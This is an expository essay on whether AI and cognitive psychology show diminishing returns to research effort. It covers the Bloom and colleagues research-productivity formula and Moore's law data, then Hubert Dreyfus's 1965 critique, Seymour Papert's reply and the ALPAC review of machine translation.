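# Whether research in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology shows diminishing returns to effort

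## The claim and the arithmetic of research returns

A field of research shows diminishing returns when each further unit of effort produces less progress than the one before. Since the mid-1960s, critics have said this of artificial intelligence (AI), which tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, and of cognitive psychology, which developed alongside AI and studies how people perceive, remember and reason. In its simplest form, the criticism is that both fields had their early successes on easy problems and have since made less and less progress with more and more effort. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) described "early, dramatic success" followed by "diminishing returns, disenchantment, and, in some cases, pessimism".

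In everyday use, "diminishing returns" can describe either a field that is dying or one that is doing very well but requires increasing effort. Economists who study innovation have a formula that distinguishes the two cases.

### Two fields that began as one

The AI that Dreyfus attacked used symbolic methods, in which people write explicit symbols, rules and search procedures for the machine. A symbolic chess program stores a description of the board, the legal moves and a rule for scoring positions, and it searches through moves and replies for a line that scores well. The number of lines multiplies with each move the program looks ahead, so programmers added heuristics, rules of thumb that limit the search to promising lines.

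Cognitive simulation aims instead to make the machine solve a problem by the same steps as a person, so that the program can serve as a theory of human thinking. The best-known early example is the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. It compares the present state of a problem with the goal, picks an operation that reduces the difference, and repeats. To test it as psychology, Newell and Simon compared, step by step, what a person said while working through a logic problem with the record of the program's operations. The match was partial, but in 1961, as Dreyfus quotes them, they thought the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. This work belongs to the wider school of information-processing psychology, which treats perceiving, remembering and reasoning as operations on information and holds that a programmer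 could in principle write those operations down.

Newell and Simon had good reasons to treat the engineering and the psychology as one enterprise. If chess masters find their moves by heuristics, a psychologist who discovers those heuristics has also discovered how to prune a chess program's search. Likewise, a program that runs is a theory of thinking with no gaps for the reader to fill in. Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

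Still, a symbolic program can do very well as engineering without explaining anything about people, and this happened early. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote a program that used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 chosen theorems in logic. Hao Wang's program used no heuristics and proved all 52 in under five minutes. AI and cognitive psychology may therefore have quite different returns to effort.

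For critics of that period, the "traditional methods" of AI were the symbolic ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, trace a rival tradition to the early 1950s, when one group of pioneers saw the computer as a device for manipulating symbols and another saw it as a means of modelling the brain. Brain models eventually led to modern machine learning, in which researchers fit a system's behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand. Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, is now the established method, and critics make the same charge against it that Dreyfus made against symbolic programs.

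### Four claims under one name

People who say that a field has diminishing returns may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Crowding lowers the returns to research effort at a given time. A laboratory that doubles its staff this year will probably less than double its output, because some of the new staff will repeat each other's work and some will be less able than the existing staff. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

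Each advance takes more work than the last because researchers solve the easy problems first. Even a lone researcher, who could not duplicate anyone else's work, would face this difficulty.

A slowdown is a fall in the rate of progress. Progress may hold steady even when each advance takes more effort, provided total effort grows fast enough to compensate. A field may also slow down because its funders have left, even if advances are no harder to make.

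A ceiling, finally, is a limit that no amount of effort will pass, at least with the methods in use. Dreyfus asked whether AI resembled a body nearing the speed of light, for which each gain in speed is harder than the last, or a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber's returns may be excellent until he reaches the top branch. Dreyfus believed that AI was in the climber's position, which is a much stronger claim than that further progress required more effort.

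### The formula

The modern argument about research returns revolves around one paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which had circulated since 2017 as a working paper. Its four economists begin from a piece of accounting:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the percentage by which some measure of technology, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre, rises in a year. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it. If research productivity stays constant, a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate forever, as many models of economic growth assume.

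Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective" researchers, rather than the actual headcount, by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of a skilled worker. This gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gives the example of an industry that spends 20 million dollars on research in 1950, when a scientist earns 20,000, and 80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns 80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. The method includes spending on equipment and materials. It also gives less weight to weaker recruits if they earn less, so it already allows for some of the crowding.

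One can measure research effort in researchers, papers, money or computing power, and the choice may determine whether returns appear to diminish. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by publications and results by years of life saved. By these measures, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. When they counted only publications on clinical trials, it fell by a factor of 4.8. Both measures of productivity rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so the first gains in a field do not always take the least effort.

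To see why research productivity falls, one needs a fuller form of the equation. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses the following, apart from the constant θ, which he sets to one:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology and R is the research effort that goes into it at a given time. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale and depends on the field and the units of measurement.

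The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much crowding reduces the gain from adding researchers. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth; when λ is one half, doubling it raises growth by only about 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder progress becomes as A rises. When β is 0, progress never gets harder. When β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth from the same number of researchers, and when β is 3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth.

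Suppose now that the technology grows at a steady percentage. The left side of the equation is then constant, so on the right side R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of the technology. Rearranged, this gives

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/β = r

The ratio r, called the returns parameter, is the number of doublings in a technology's level produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort. Annual figures can be used in place of cumulative ones when effort has long grown at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate. Doubling cumulative research quadruples the technology's level if r is 2 and raises it by about 41 percent if r is one half. When λ is 1, the relation holds even without steady growth, since integrating the formula shows that A^β rises linearly with cumulative effort.

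This formula can express three of the four claims. Crowding means that λ is below 1, and rising difficulty means that β is above 0. Progress slows when effort grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty, that is, when λ times the growth rate of effort is less than β times the growth rate of the technology. The formula can't express a ceiling, because A keeps rising as long as somebody does the research, however large β is. A good fit to a field's past record is therefore no evidence that the field has no ceiling.

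Economists do not agree on a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1, arguing that wages already adjust for weaker recruits and that crowding should matter less when a field expands over decades than when it doubles in a year. Research productivity still fell when they repeated their main calculations with a λ of three quarters. The choice of λ does not affect the value of r under steady growth, because r is the ratio of two observable growth rates. It only changes how much of the difficulty one attributes to crowding and how much to later advances requiring more research.

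### Moore's law

The best-documented case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is a growth rate of about 35 percent a year with the continuous compounding that economists use, or 41 percent from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues gathered data on the research spending of some thirty semiconductor firms and eleven equipment makers and found that the effective number of researchers behind this growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.7 percent a year.

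In the semiconductor industry, the growth rate stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. By this measure, the industry's research opportunities look largely exhausted.

In the same figures, chip density grew 35 percent a year and research effort grew 6.7 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Counting in doublings gives the same result. In 43 years chip density doubled about 21 times, a rise of about three million-fold, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That is not a poor return, since each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density, or a 32-fold improvement.

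The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so under steady growth it falls exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever the value of β. The 18-fold fall in productivity is the inverse of the 18-fold rise in effort. A steep fall may therefore mean only that many people have entered a field, and people tend to enter fields that pay. Bloom and colleagues explain the semiconductor figures this way. Computers are useful for nearly everything, so demand for better chips has grown fast enough to justify ever more research.

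The table compares research productivity and β across technologies, using figures from Bloom and colleagues. The last column is 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1.

| Technology | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US listed firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 (seed research) | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
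| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 (seed research) | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (seed research) | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Research productivity fell twice as fast in chips as in cotton, yet a doubling of research produced about twelve times as many doublings in chips. Semiconductors rank first by r, by a wide margin, even though they are among the worst of these fields when ranked by the decline in research productivity alone.

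Even with a high r, progress slows if research effort stops growing. If the semiconductor industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the formula with a β of 0.2 implies that the annual growth rate of chip density would have halved after about 14 years and fallen to about 9 percent by 2014. Chips would then have held about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of three million times as many. Most of the industry's progress therefore came from expanding its research effort.

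The figure of 5 depends heavily on whose research one counts. Effort rose only 8-fold under the narrowest definition of semiconductor research that Bloom and colleagues tried, which would put r at about 7, and 26-fold under the broadest, which would put it at about 4.6. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that increase reflects the company's growth more than the difficulty of the problem. On all the industry-wide counts, r is well above 1.

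The measure of progress is also open to dispute, because transistor counts miss other goals of chip research, such as energy efficiency. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an issue of his newsletter What's New Under the Sun, Clancy accepts that a better measure would make the research look more productive, but he doubts that it could remove the decline. For that, the share of semiconductor research aimed at density would have to have fallen from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. His argument seems right for research productivity, but any progress that transistor counts miss would raise the technology's growth rate and therefore r.

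Researchers have since made similar estimates of r for machine learning, where effort and progress are both harder to count than they are for chips. The value 1 is particularly important there because it is a threshold in arguments about AI systems that do AI research.

### Whether linear progress counts as decline

Many readers of Bloom and colleagues have felt that the comparison is rigged. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, heard the paper discussed at a conference and asked whether it is fair to compare a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of scientists. The numbers of transistors and scientists both rise exponentially, and their percentage growth rates are both flat, so he thought productivity would look constant if the same measure were used for both.

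Alexander's second plot shows r, the ratio of density growth to effort growth. Density grew by about 35 percent a year throughout and effort by about 7 percent, so r held steady at about 5. He is right that something stayed constant, namely the number of doublings of density per doubling of effort, but this is compatible with an 18-fold rise in the effort needed for each doubling of density.

Michael Webb, one of the four economists, defended the comparison at the same conference. He argued that discoveries in this field naturally take the form of percentage improvements. A new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5 percent more of them on a chip, whether the chip previously held a hundred or a million. If discoveries are percentage improvements, percentage growth per researcher is the proper measure of discoveries per researcher. Counting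 transistors instead would give an absurd result, since the average effective researcher of 2014 would seem about 165,000 times as productive as the researcher of 1971.

Alexander's other argument, which is in tension with his first, is that we should have expected constant growth from exponentially rising effort. Psychology began with Wilhelm Wundt and a few friends. If ten of them found ten insights worth a textbook page each, Alexander argues, we should not expect today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists to find a hundred thousand such insights in a generation. Similarly, if economic growth had kept pace with the 25-fold rise in researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 percent a year. But textbook insights are an absolute count, so his objection to percentages does not apply to them, and in his example the number of insights per psychologist has collapsed. Alexander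 agrees that researchers made the easiest discoveries first. He denies only that the result is surprising or that better institutions could fix it.

Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) makes a more thorough case for linear progress. It examines total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, which economists use as a rough index of technology. Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as textbooks assume. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it rises by about 0.0245 every year after that. By the late 1980s it has doubled, so the same yearly increase is a growth rate half as large as at the start. On this view, the well-known slowdown of American productivity never happened, and economists saw one because they were comparing linear growth with an exponential curve.

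His evidence comes mostly from comparing forecasts. He fitted a linear and an exponential model to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict the years 1984 to 2019. The linear forecast came close, while the exponential one was far too high. Across 23 countries and 129 years, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's. The American trend is not perfectly straight, because the yearly increase became larger around 1930, after the spread of electricity. The latest version of the work, *Is Growth Additive?* by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian methods. It bases its main claim on the United States and describes the international series as consistent with that claim, whereas a February 2026 draft had claimed strong evidence across countries.

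This is a serious argument against the claim of a slowdown. Against the claim of rising cost it has little force, because the forecasts leave effort out of account. Bloom and colleagues put the rise in American research effort since the 1930s at a factor of 23. If productivity went up by the same step each year throughout, then each step took roughly twenty times as many effective researchers at the end as at the beginning. (Their measure of effort is generous, since it includes spending on films, music and books, but no plausible correction would remove a factor of twenty.)

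Clancy's reply to the objection begins with an example about recipes. Suppose a culinary scientist invents one new recipe a year. With ten recipes in the book, the collection grows by 10 percent a year, and with a hundred it grows by 1 percent, although inventing a recipe has become no harder. What's New Under the Sun grants that this point is entirely reasonable, and adds that models of economic growth assume almost exactly the same thing, namely that a constant quantity of real research resources (people, kitchens, instruments and computers) produces a constant number of innovations.

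A constant number of effective researchers does not mean a constant budget, because wages rise as an economy grows richer. A budget that would pay for a thousand researchers therefore buys better equipment every year, so real research resources grow as knowledge accumulates. If each unit of those resources kept producing the same number of innovations, innovations would become more numerous each year, and progress would continue at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues tested that prediction and found that it failed.

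The reply works best for the economy as a whole, where technology and research budgets grow together. Wages rise by a few percent a year at most, and no laboratory's equipment improves fast enough to expect the same staff to deliver 35 percent growth a year forever. For chips, the case for measuring progress in percentages has to depend on Webb's argument about the nature of a discovery.

Clancy's other, more practical reply is that people have come to expect computers to become twice as fast every few years and incomes to rise by a few percent a year, and that maintaining this pace takes steadily more effort, whatever one calls the effort's productivity. Bloom and colleagues concede much of the point about words, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

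Much of the disagreement goes away when it is stated in terms of β. With a constant number of researchers, a β of 0 gives constant percentage growth, and a β of 1 gives constant absolute steps, as with the recipes. Between 0 and 1, the steps still get larger each year, but less than in proportion to the level. Above 1, even the absolute steps shrink. The linear-progress objection amounts to a proposal that economists treat 1 instead of 0 as the β of a healthy field.

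Semiconductors comfortably pass that easier test, with a β of 0.2, but the American economy fails it. Jones puts its β at about 3 and remarks that even unit improvements in productivity are becoming harder to achieve. Total factor productivity can change for reasons unrelated to ideas, so the exact figure may be off, but it would have to be three times too high for the linear view to hold.

Whether corn research shows diminishing returns depends on how effort is counted. Clancy notes that from 1980 to 2008, total American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Annual growth therefore slipped from 1.5 to 1 percent, but by the linear standard, which measures bushels added, progress had not become harder. Bloom and colleagues count only research on corn, which rose at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009, or 23-fold if only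 seed research is included. By that count, even the bushels gained per researcher fell.

A critic who claims that AI or psychology shows diminishing returns first has to choose a unit of output, because chess programs and theories of memory have no fixed unit like the bushel of corn. A field that adds the same number of findings every year looks steady when the new findings are counted, but seems to be declining when they are measured as a percentage of all earlier findings.

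## Dreyfus's case for stagnation in 1965 and Papert's reply

In 1957 Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Finally, psychological theories would become computer programs. Dreyfus began his 1965 review of the field with this list. He hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967, when the ten years were up, to compare the predictions with their results, but he thought enough time had already passed for a first comparison.

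The review grew out of Dreyfus's consulting for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation where his brother worked. Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), students there told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. RAND hired him to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. He concluded that they were on the wrong track, and RAND released his report over their objections.

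### The record in four areas

Dreyfus sorted the most important work into game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition, and looked for what he called signs of stagnation in each.

Chess programming had started well. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. A year later Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon followed in 1958 with a more elaborate program, but a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960. In Dreyfus's view, chess programs had moved to a full-size board in nine years but still played badly. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an exception, playing a fairly interesting game by 1955 and later beating a former Connecticut champion.

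The first success in problem solving was the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon's theorem-proving program of 1957. Two years later the General Problem Solver could work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating anyone. By December 1962 Newell had admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

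Hao Wang's program proved all 52 of the theorems on which Newell and Simon's program had managed 38, and it did so without heuristics. Dreyfus cites this as evidence that heuristics are a handicap in formal logic, and it does count against Newell and Simon's method. But it is also awkward for his case for stagnation, because this is the only place in his review where two programs are tested on the same problems, and the score improved.

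Dreyfus wrote that translation had "the most unequivocal failure". Anthony Oettinger built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five American government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation. Researchers mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed the work in 1960, said researchers had been optimistic early on because they solved a great many problems in the first year and believed that only a few remained, but those few were the hard ones. By 1963 Oettinger thought the outlook was grim, and his laboratory at Harvard had dropped Russian to study English syntax.

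Dreyfus's evidence on pattern recognition was the print reader, a machine that turns printed pages into text. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected one within about two years. In 1959 Bar-Hillel gave five years as the best estimate. In 1963 Oettinger could foresee only machines that read very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus remarked that the horizon for print readers seemed to be "receding at an accelerating rate". Over the same period, flight to the moon had gone from science fiction to a project well under way.

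However, pattern recognition fits Dreyfus's general account badly, because he concedes that the field had no simple early successes. A field that was hard from the start may have poor returns, but this history is not evidence that they diminished.

### What the pattern has to show

Dreyfus concluded from these cases that early success on simple tasks, or low-quality work on complex ones, was followed by diminishing returns. He said explicitly that he measured progress "solely against the expectations of those working in the field". Broken predictions are good evidence that researchers forecast badly, but they are a weak test of returns to effort. Suppose chess programs had improved by the same amount every year and would need forty years to reach the championship, while their programmers promised it in ten. A critic who looked in the eighth year would find a huge gap between promise and performance,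 but no decline in the rate of progress.

A shortfall is far from enough to establish his wider argument. He held that AI faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree, rather than a continuum, like the approach to the speed of light, and that "the boundary is near". To locate this boundary, he divided intelligent activity into four areas. Machines had succeeded at rote association, as in a mechanical dictionary, and at simple formal systems, such as elementary logic and checkers. They had failed at everyday activities that people do without explicit rules, such as using language, and at formal systems too complex to search exhaustively, such as chess.

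Dreyfus held that people manage in these last two areas by forms of thought that a digital computer cannot have. In his account, a chess player notices that a rook looks exposed before he starts to calculate, because his marginal awareness of pieces all over the board has already drawn his attention to it. People also tell the essential from the accidental and tolerate ambiguity as far as the situation allows. The title of his paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, comes from a comparison with the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by similar means. Physicists eventually made gold from lead by changing the atomic nucleus.

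The record does not favour Dreyfus's hypothesis of a discontinuity over that of a continuum, because both predict it. On a continuum, the easy problems are also solved first and the later ones take more effort. To favour a discontinuity, the record would have to show that performance had stopped responding to effort, and that it had stopped at the border between his areas. Dreyfus would also have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as a small machine or an unfinished program. Even then, he would have to extend the conclusion from the machines of 1960 to every digital computer that anyone might build.

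Dreyfus also made philosophical arguments that did not depend on AI's record. The reviewer of his later book in The New York Review of Books considered these the more important part of his case and the old failures "of decreasing relevance" to the prospects of AI. But the reviewer also found that the philosophical arguments left the issue open. If so, Dreyfus's case still depends largely on the record.

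### Papert's objections

The fullest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and one of the leaders of MIT's robot project. He wrote a long memorandum, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), and marked it as a draft not for distribution. In it he calls the claim of stagnation the keystone of Dreyfus's argument and tries to refute it. The tone is contemptuous throughout, and many pages concern Dreyfus's competence more than AI, but several of the objections are good.

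Papert's most basic objection is that Dreyfus never says how he measures progress, or how much of it would prove him wrong. Dreyfus asks whether computers can play chess, when the sensible question is how well a given computer plays. This objection is correct, but it also applies to Papert's memorandum, where he asserts that anyone who observes the machines will see steady progress but offers no series of scores or dates to prove it.

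Dreyfus's choice of programs is also questionable. Papert points out that most of them come from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers. Such a sample could produce the pattern by itself, since it shows each program when it first appeared and leaves out what followed. Dreyfus missed newer work, including Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems stated in English and Thomas Evans's program for the geometrical analogies found in intelligence tests. The criticism is justified for games and problem solving, but less so for translation, where Dreyfus draws on surveys from 1960, 1963 and 1964. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1972) adds a second phase of research, from 1962 to 1967, and discusses Bobrow and Evans at length.

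Papert also says that the early chess programs were almost certainly full of programming errors and had played too few games for anyone to find them. Dreyfus's own text supports Papert on this point. Dreyfus quotes the programmers' warning that their program was not yet fully debugged, and he counts only five or six games. A loss by such a program is poor evidence about what computers can do. It is unclear how far errors explain the other failures, since chess is the only example Papert works out.

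Papert objects that Dreyfus never asks whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert's rough figures of 30 legal moves in an average chess position and 7 in checkers allow an estimate of the gain. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, requires examining about 118,000 sequences (7^6) in checkers and 729 million (30^6) in chess. Each further move multiplies the work in chess by 30, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds about two moves of depth, and a millionfold increase adds about four.

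Those are steeply diminishing returns, and to that extent Dreyfus was right about the effect of exponential growth. But the difficulty is like approaching the speed of light rather than reaching the top of a tree, because more computing power always adds some depth. A better way of choosing moves also reduces the power needed to search deeper. If a program examines only the six most plausible moves in each position, the thousandfold increase lets it search nearly four moves deeper instead of two.

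The same arithmetic weakens the distinction Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. He had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert shows that this is infeasible. With only five legal moves at each turn, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences, and a machine examining a million per second would take about three years to choose a single move. In the 1972 version, Dreyfus wrote "all plausible moves" instead. With that correction, a checkers program must also judge which moves are worth examining, so the difference between the two games becomes one of degree.

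Papert answers the comparison with the moon project by pointing to money. He says its research budget was 10,000 times that for print readers, but gives no source. In his account, the obstacle to print readers was cost rather than principle. They had to read more cheaply per word than a human transcriber, and they began to do so as computing became cheaper. By 1968, several dozen kinds were on sale. Dreyfus's later book tends to confirm this. It quotes a 1968 conference paper in which Laveen Kanal and B. Chandrasekaran report that machines could read print in many typefaces but could not yet read handwriting in joined letters. The book repeats Dreyfus's comparison with the moon and his image of a receding horizon, but now applies them to translation.

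He had a different kind of answer about the recognition of print. Murray Eden, who worked on pattern recognition, had written that each successful method worked for the set of patterns its designers had in mind and probably for no other. If so, the successes were separate engineering feats that did not add up to progress toward general recognition. That is a reasonable doubt about what counts as progress, but it is no longer a claim that the work had stalled.

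Papert also argues that a maturing science looks stagnant to outsiders. The pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes and flew them, whereas a metallurgist who solves a problem for a supersonic airliner may be unable to build or fly one. Dreyfus had mocked a robot at MIT that took minutes to pick up a block. The experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change, and they cut the time tenfold while his article was in press. The example is fair, but the argument is too convenient as a general defence, because researchers in a field that really had stalled could use it too. It needs independent evidence that the technical problems are being solved.

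### How much effort chess had received

A claim of diminishing returns presupposes that the effort was large. Dreyfus says that chess machines had hardly improved "in spite of a great investment of time, energy, and ink". Papert replies that all the experiments Dreyfus discusses took far less programming than a new programming language or a large time-sharing system, which lets many people use one computer at once. He adds that Samuel's checkers program had improved gradually, and that no equally gifted programmer had yet given chess as much dedicated work.

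Neither Dreyfus nor Papert gives figures for hours or salaries. But if Papert is even roughly right, the contrast between checkers and chess may reflect how hard people had tried, and the poor chess programs are little evidence of what a serious effort would achieve. Papert was well placed to know what such projects required, and the short list of chess programs in Dreyfus's paper is consistent with Papert's account.

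Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, MacHack, provided something like a test. Greenblatt had better programming tools than his predecessors, and he designed the program to be easy to understand and modify. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against it, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

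Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the art in 1965, not making a prediction, and the context of the phrase supports him. Papert's reply is stronger than the joke in the newsletter. If Greenblatt's program is not a significant development, because it plays below champion level or does not think like a person, then Dreyfus was not justified in calling researchers deluded for expecting programs of ordinary human competence. If it is significant, then the evidence Dreyfus used to place the boundary nearby proved misleading within about two years. Either way, the claim that the boundary is near loses most of its content.

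MacHack's one win over Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, is weak evidence of improvement, but the program also won a few tournament games. Programs had evidently improved since a child beat one in 1960. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus replied that MacHack had since "reached a point of saturation", having lost every tournament game for two years, and was at best a class C amateur. He also noted that it once examined 26,000 possibilities over fifteen minutes to find an excellent move, where a human player considers one or two hundred. This is good evidence that the program and human players chose moves differently, but it does not show that the program's method could never reach championship level, as a computer did three decades after Simon's deadline.

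By that deadline, in November 1967, no computer was close to winning the championship, and Dreyfus was right that the prediction had failed. Papert's own record on the prediction is worse than his memorandum suggests. As late as November 1966, at a RAND symposium, he defended Simon's forecast as a reasonable statement of what researchers thought possible in the near future.

Dreyfus mocked the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for hailing a machine's "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, an elementary theorem whose supposedly new proof dates back to antiquity. According to Papert, no machine was involved. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had found the proof by hand in 1956 while trying out rules for a future program, and the story became exaggerated as people retold it. The program that Gelernter then built on Minsky's rules was proving harder theorems by 1958, such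 as one about the diagonals of a trapezoid. The early success was therefore greater than Dreyfus allowed, but it does little to support Gelernter's forecast about number theory, which Papert does not defend.

### Four kinds of barrier

Papert also classified the barriers to building an intelligent robot. Turing barriers, named after Alan Turing, are absolute, since there are things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers are limits in researchers' present knowledge. Economic barriers depend on whether officials in Washington will pay for a hundred man-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits. People barriers exist because few people have the talent and knowledge to develop new ideas.

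These barriers respond differently to effort. More money removes an economic barrier at once and a people barrier slowly, as new researchers finish their training. It may do little against a theory barrier until somebody has the right idea, and it does nothing against a Turing barrier. Slow progress looks the same in all four cases. Researchers can identify the barrier by adding one kind of resource and watching the result, but in the mid-1960s hardly anyone had done this for chess or theorem proving.

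Papert expected intelligence to come from a large amount of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. An intelligent system would therefore have to be big, and a lone programmer with limited access to a computer shouldn't expect to build one. For this reason, he considered the economic and people barriers the main ones. He gave no proof of this, but his account predicts, unlike Dreyfus's, that larger programs with more knowledge will perform better.

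Papert read Dreyfus as describing a Turing barrier, but Dreyfus's own wording is less clear. In 1965 he said that significant progress in language and complex formal systems must await computers "of an entirely different sort". In 1972 he called human ways of dealing with a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". The first half of that phrase describes a Turing barrier, and the second half describes a theory barrier, which a new technique might remove.

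The end of work on the General Problem Solver fits a theory barrier quite well. In 1967 Newell and his colleague George Ernst announced that they were retiring the program's code. The program filled so much of the computer's memory that it could tackle only modest problems, which supports Papert's point about size. But Dreyfus quotes Newell and Ernst's admission that with a larger memory "conceptual difficulties would remain", which supports his own case.

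### The case with a budget

Dreyfus's case is strongest on translation, where the effort was substantial, the programs had many authors, and people outside the dispute judged the results. It is also the only area for which he gives a figure for effort. In the 1972 book, he raises his figure for spending in the ten years after the mechanical dictionary from $16 million to about $20 million. He also cites a 1966 National Academy of Sciences committee that compared machine translations with human ones. The committee found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no "immediate or predictable prospect" of any.

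A single total is still not enough to estimate returns. Calculating research productivity, or the returns parameter r, requires knowing how spending grew from year to year and how the quality of translations changed with it. The committee's finding is about whether translations were useful, and translations may improve for years without reaching that threshold. Bar-Hillel's remark about the first year is the best evidence that returns fell over time, since he says that researchers solved the simplest problems early and then met very hard ones. His account supports the claim that each advance took more work than the last, but it does not show whether the work was approaching a limit.

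Papert offers little to counter the record on machine translation. He concedes that some simple-minded attempts to resolve ambiguity had failed, but says everyone knew the problem was serious without Dreyfus pointing it out. He disputes Dreyfus's explanation, which was that a computer translating a sentence falls into a circle because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context consists of the other words. Papert replies with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be found without the other, yet any schoolchild can solve for both together and get 100 and 1.

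Papert shows that the circle does not prove impossibility. He leaves open how large a system of such dependencies a computer can handle in practice, and acknowledges that mathematicians did not know the answer even for ordinary linear equations. Nobody could yet write down the equations for language, and after ten years and 16 million dollars the problem was clearer but no solution was in sight.

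## What symbolic methods achieved after 1965

Dreyfus knew roughly what machine translation had cost, but he had no yearly figures and no measurements of how well people could read the translations. The National Academy of Sciences review that he later cited included some of each. The Academy had formed its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 to advise the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which had paid for the research.

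### What twenty million dollars bought in translation

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) itemises spending of $19.8 million over about ten years. Almost half came from the Air Force. Its annual spending rose from $400,000 in 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959, fell to about $560,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965. By 1965 the Air Force had spent nearly three times as much in total as it had by 1959.

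The committee printed recent output from four systems, each translating the same Russian article on space biology. One of them translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and remarked that these were more readable. The 1954 program worked on simple or selected text, such as "TNT is prepared from coal", while the later systems had to translate ordinary scientific writing, so the comparison does not show that translation got worse over ten years of spending. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, warned that "small-scale experiments and work with miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive".

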